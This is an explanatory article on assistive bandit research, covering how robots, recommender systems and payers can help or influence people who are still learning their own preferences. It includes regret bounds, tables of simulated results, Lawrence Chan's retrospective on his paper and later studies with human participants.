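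The proof in Chan and colleagues uses the same argument. Once the person and the robot both choose the known arm in the same round, they choose it forever. This happens with positive probability, so their average regret per round doesn't shrink to zero.

In this example, the greedy learner would abandon the better arm 43% of the time without the robot. With the robot, the probability of getting stuck on the worse arm is between 30% and 43%, because the robot sometimes keeps pulling the better arm for a while after she has stopped suggesting it. The robot therefore doesn't cause the problem, but it fails to correct her mistake when it could.

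To correct it, the robot can set aside some rounds for exploring each arm. These rounds become rarer but never stop. In all other rounds, the robot pulls the arm the person has suggested most often. For example, if it explores only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and splits those rounds among the arms, it explores in 100 of the first 10,000 rounds and 1,000 of the first million.

Chan and colleagues prove that the average regret then shrinks to zero, provided the person suggests the arm with the highest average reward more often than any other. The exploratory pulls bring each arm's average close to its true mean, so the person comes to favour the best arm and the robot follows.

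This robot doesn't need to infer whether a person avoids an arm because they choose greedily or because they have a low prior. Enough trials would correct Omar's pessimism and make up for Lena's lack of foresight. But the robot would also make someone with a suspected allergy eat the food, so forced exploration is suitable only when a bad trial does little harm.

### What five choices reveal

Chan and colleagues also tested how much a robot can infer by watching without intervening. A simulated person made five choices among four arms that paid 1 or 0, with every success rate equally likely at the start. The researchers calculated what an observer should believe about the four success rates, first using the person's actual learning rule and then assuming the person was noisily optimal.

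The score is the logarithm of the probability density that the observer assigns to the true rates. The prior scores 0, so an observer with a negative score would have scored higher by ignoring the choices.

| Person's actual rule | Score with the correct rule | Score assuming noisily optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 |
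| Upper credible limit | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Gittins index | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Noisily optimal | 1.55 | 1.55 |

(The upper credible limit rule is a Bayesian relative of UCB with softmax noise, which researchers have used as a model of human choices.)

Modelling the learning improves the score for every learner. For the epsilon-greedy person, the correct model raises the density at the true rates to about 1.6 times its prior value, while the noisily optimal model lowers it to about 0.8 times. The paper's text mentions only epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling as cases where the wrong model does worse than the prior, but its figures show the lowest score for the upper credible limit rule.

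The wrong model can do this much damage because it treats early guesses as informed choices. Suppose a learner picks an arm at random, gets a reward of 1 and stays with that arm for the next four rounds. An observer who assumes she already knows how rewarding each arm is counts all five choices as separate evidence that she prefers that arm, when she may never have tried the others.

Someone who really does know the arms reveals more in five choices than any of the learners do.

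### Why a poor learner can be easy to help

Win-stay-lose-shift is a poor rule for a person playing alone, but a person who follows it reveals with each suggestion whether the last pull gave a reward of 1 or 0. The robot can therefore infer the rewards from the suggestions and run the best available bandit algorithm instead of following the suggestions. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can achieve the lowest regret possible in an ordinary bandit with rewards of 1 or 0.

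A greedy person reveals much less. If arm A has paid on eight of ten pulls and arm B on two of ten, she will suggest A next whether the latest pull of A paid or not.

The suggestions must contain enough information for the robot to identify the best arm. Mutual information, $I$, measures how much they reveal about which arm is best, in bits. If there are $N$ arms, each equally likely to be the best, and the robot pulls a worse one in round $t$ with probability at most $f(t)$, then

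$$I \geq (1 - f(t))\log_2 N - 1.$$

Identifying one of $N$ equally likely arms takes $\log_2 N$ bits. The proof uses Fano's inequality, which limits how often a guess can be right given the information it is based on. With four arms and a 10% chance of error, the suggestions must carry at least 0.8 bits.

The bound is loose. With two arms, it is zero or negative, and therefore uninformative. The subtracted 1 is the maximum possible uncertainty, in bits, about whether a guess is right. Replacing it with the actual uncertainty gives a stronger bound. For a 10% chance of error, the stronger bound is 0.53 bits with two arms and 1.37 bits with four.

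The person can't pass on information she doesn't have, so her suggestions must also carry at least this much information about the rewards she has seen. The robot therefore has to make sure she samples the arms. If it always pulls the arm that currently looks best, it may not get the information it needs.

To test these ideas, Chan and colleagues trained a neural network to play the robot in simulated games with four arms and 50 rounds. The network had a memory of earlier suggestions and pulls, so the researchers didn't have to calculate explicitly what the robot should believe about the person's beliefs. A person using win-stay-lose-shift had an average regret of 3.5 with the robot's help, compared with 3.2 for the best unassisted rule. The help improved her reward by 3.75, so her regret without it would have been about 7.3.

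The researchers then compared about a dozen rules, including more and less random versions of epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling. Regret with assistance tended to be lower when a rule's first five choices revealed more about the best arm (correlation −0.82). Less random rules were generally easier to assist. The correlation supports the theory, but many of the rules were variants of the same two, so the correlation may be weaker across a wider range of learners.

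### When the robot assumes the wrong rule

Chan and colleagues also paired each trained robot with people who followed other rules. The table shows how much reward the person gained or lost over 50 rounds compared with playing alone. Each column is a rule the robot assumed the person followed.

| Person's actual rule | Epsilon-greedy | Win-stay-lose-shift | Thompson sampling | Upper credible limit | Gittins index | Noisily optimal |
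|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.94 | 3.75 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.44 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | 1.76 | −1.19 | 2.51 | 2.43 | 0.74 | 1.28 |
| Gittins index | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| Noisily optimal | 0.24 | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.28 | −3.09 | 1.46 |

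When the robot ignored learning and assumed the person was noisily optimal, every kind of learner except the one using the upper credible limit rule did worse than with no robot. Assuming the wrong learning rule gave a better result than ignoring learning in 16 of 20 mismatches. Some mismatches were still harmful, and the epsilon-greedy person benefited only when the robot assumed the correct rule.

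Mistaking an expert for a learner did less damage than the reverse. The noisily optimal person gained from four of the five robots built for learners, and lost only with the one that assumed a Gittins index. If a designer doesn't know whether a user is still learning, these results are a reason to assume that she is.

Assuming that the person was an epsilon-greedy learner was the robot's safest choice for imperfect learners, since it helped all four. The paper says that assuming a Gittins index hurts performance "across the board", but the table shows a gain of 0.74 for learners who use the upper credible limit rule.

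Small differences in the table should be interpreted with some caution. Even when the robot had the correct model, the Gittins index person did 0.71 worse with it than alone, although the robot could have avoided any loss by copying her suggestions. Chan and colleagues attribute this to imperfect training, which could also account for other differences of that size.

### Exploring on the person's behalf

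In another version of the game, the robot moves first in each round. It either pulls an arm itself or lets the person pull one, so it can see what she would choose only by giving up control for that round.

The trained robot usually went through three stages. It first pulled the arms about equally often, so that the person could learn what each was worth. It then let her choose for a while and watched. For the remaining rounds, it pulled the arm it estimated to be best. A robot trained to help a noisily optimal person skipped the first stage, because that person already knew what each arm was worth.

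In another version, the person and the robot took turns. In both versions, help lowered the regret of people using epsilon-greedy, win-stay-lose-shift or the upper credible limit rule, but a robot that ignored the person's learning was worse than no robot in almost every case. Win-stay-lose-shift was less useful when they took turns because the person's choices now determined which arm was pulled. The robot could still infer a failure from a shift to a random arm, but the shift could also waste a round.

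### Recommending to someone who is still learning

Recommender systems often assume that a user who clicks on an item already knows her own tastes. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) instead models a user who learns how much she likes each type of item by trying it. The system recommends one item at a time and sees only whether she accepts it. She rejects an item only when her experience makes another look clearly better, meaning that the lower end of the other item's confidence interval is at or above the upper end of the rejected item's.

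A new user accepts almost anything, so her acceptances reveal little about her preferences. Her rejections reveal more, but an early one may come from a single bad experience. The proposed method therefore first builds up her experience, moving to another item whenever she rejects one. Once she has accepted enough items, it keeps recommending the one with the fewest acceptances and drops each item the first time she rejects it.

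To find the best item with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the system needs a number of recommendations roughly proportional to $1/\delta$. With ten items and the usual UCB confidence widths, the first phase alone takes 200 acceptances for a 10% chance of error in the second phase, 2,000 for 1% and 20,000 for 0.1%. A system that saw the rewards would need only about three times as much data for 0.1% as for 10%, because the amount it needs grows with $\log(1/\delta)$.

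Yao and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the $1/\delta$ rate in their setting. The system can't check whether the user has been unlucky, so it has to wait until she has enough experience that her mistakes are rare.

The follow-up by Yao, Li and colleagues (2022), *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations*, describes items by their features, as in a linear bandit. The system offers the user two items in each round and sees which she picks. Her estimate of an item is reliable only if she has tried similar ones. If past recommendations have left her underestimating the best item, the hot stove effect can keep her rejecting it.

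The system tracks a region of tastes the user might have, and each choice she makes can rule out part of it. Before ruling anything out, it checks whether she has enough experience of the relevant features for her choice to be reliable. If she doesn't, it recommends items that broaden her experience and leaves the region unchanged. After a set number of rounds, it recommends the item it estimates to be her favourite.

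With $d$ features, the regret grows roughly in proportion to

$$d^2\, T^{\frac{1}{2}+\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1/2 and is larger for users who learn slowly or choose more erratically. If the game becomes a hundred times longer, the guaranteed average regret per round falls to about a tenth of its previous value when $\gamma = 0$, and to about a quarter when $\gamma = 0.2$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1/2, it hardly falls at all. The system doesn't need to know the user's learning rule, but it does need limits on how slowly she learns and how erratically she chooses.

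With simulated users, this method had lower regret than three standard methods for learning from comparisons. Two of them failed because they treated the user's mistakes as random noise that didn't change over time. The third did reasonably well when the user began with broad experience, but much worse when her experience was uneven. These results don't show how accurately the model describes real users.

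### Paying someone who is still learning

An assistant can also influence choices by offering payments. *When the Agent Learns Too* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023) studies a payer who offers an amount for each arm while the agent is still learning what each arm is worth to it. The payer sees only which arm the agent chooses. Examples include a utility company buying stored energy and a healthcare provider paying patients to take their medicine.

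Suppose the agent chooses A when the payer offers an extra 2 for choosing B, but switches to B when the extra payment is 3. If the agent knows what it wants, A is worth between 2 and 3 more to it than B. This works like changing the known arm's payoff to find the point of indifference, and it also reveals only differences between arms.

A learner's choices may contradict each other. After a bad first experience of B, the same agent might have refused it even for an extra 4. If A is really worth 2.5 more than B, the agent lost 1.5 by refusing. For each possible set of differences in value between the options, the payer's estimator calculates how much the agent's choices would have lost it in total, then selects the set with the smallest total. A few early mistakes therefore affect the estimate less as the agent makes more good choices.

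Dogan and colleagues assume that the agent's mistakes become rarer at a certain rate, but not that it follows a particular learning rule. They prove that a simple epsilon-greedy agent meets this condition when the payer uses their method. The payer's estimates become reliable only after the agent has mostly learned its own preferences. The payer speeds this up by first offering the highest possible payment for each arm in turn, so that the agent tries them all.

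The payer's regret grows almost in proportion to $T^{11/12}$, so making the game a hundred times longer lowers the guaranteed average loss per round by only about a third. An earlier paper, *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards* (2023), covers the simpler case in which the agent knows its own rewards and always picks the arm with the highest reward plus payment.

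Unlike the robot in the assistive bandit, the payer has its own goals and wants to pay as little as possible. An agent that understood this might try to get a better offer by hiding how much it liked an arm. The model leaves this out by assuming that the agent doesn't try to learn about the payer.

### Chan's later view, and tests with people

Lawrence Chan reviewed the assistive bandit paper in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*. The project began in 2017 as an extension of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person who knows her reward function works with a robot that doesn't. Chan and his colleagues wanted to study a person who had to experience her rewards to learn them, as someone might have to taste durian to know whether she likes it.

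The paper's first version covered more than bandits, but a machine-learning conference rejected it. Reviewers objected that most of its experiments were still on bandits, and asked what practical lessons followed from such simple examples. The published version covered only bandits, and Chan now thinks narrowing it removed most of what made the original idea interesting.

Chan also thinks that nobody in AI safety has really built on the paper. Developers came to train AI systems on a model of people's stated preferences, with no person acting alongside the system and no representation of people's uncertainty about what they want. He suspects that the paper's more detailed approach was too hard to apply to large models and not very fruitful as theory.

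He considers the lock-in of a greedy learner the paper's most important result. He still believes people often have to experience something to find out whether they like it, but he worries that the bandit setting may be too simple to be interesting. The paper also gives little guidance on building a practical assistant, since it relies on the neural network to learn how to help. He thinks even a small test with real human data would have made the paper much stronger.

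Research on the underlying question continues. Stuart Russell, who raised it in 1998, co-wrote the 2026 paper *Learning the preferences of a learning agent* with three others. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which is about hidden biases in people who use AI, cites that paper.

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) tested a related kind of assistance on 1,600 people playing a game about controlling wildfires. An AI system limited the actions they could choose from, and a setting controlled how much freedom they kept. With the best settings, people using the system did better than either people or the AI alone. This shows that an assistant can improve a series of human decisions by restricting the available actions, but the game determined the rewards, so the experiment did not test people discovering their own tastes.

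*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) studied how a robot can learn people's preferences by having them choose between possible movements. The researchers told participants beforehand that the robot, while carrying coffee, should keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from a laptop and a person. Participants then answered ten questions for each of two tasks. Because they already knew the goals, the study doesn't show how well the method would work for someone whose preferences were still forming as she answered.
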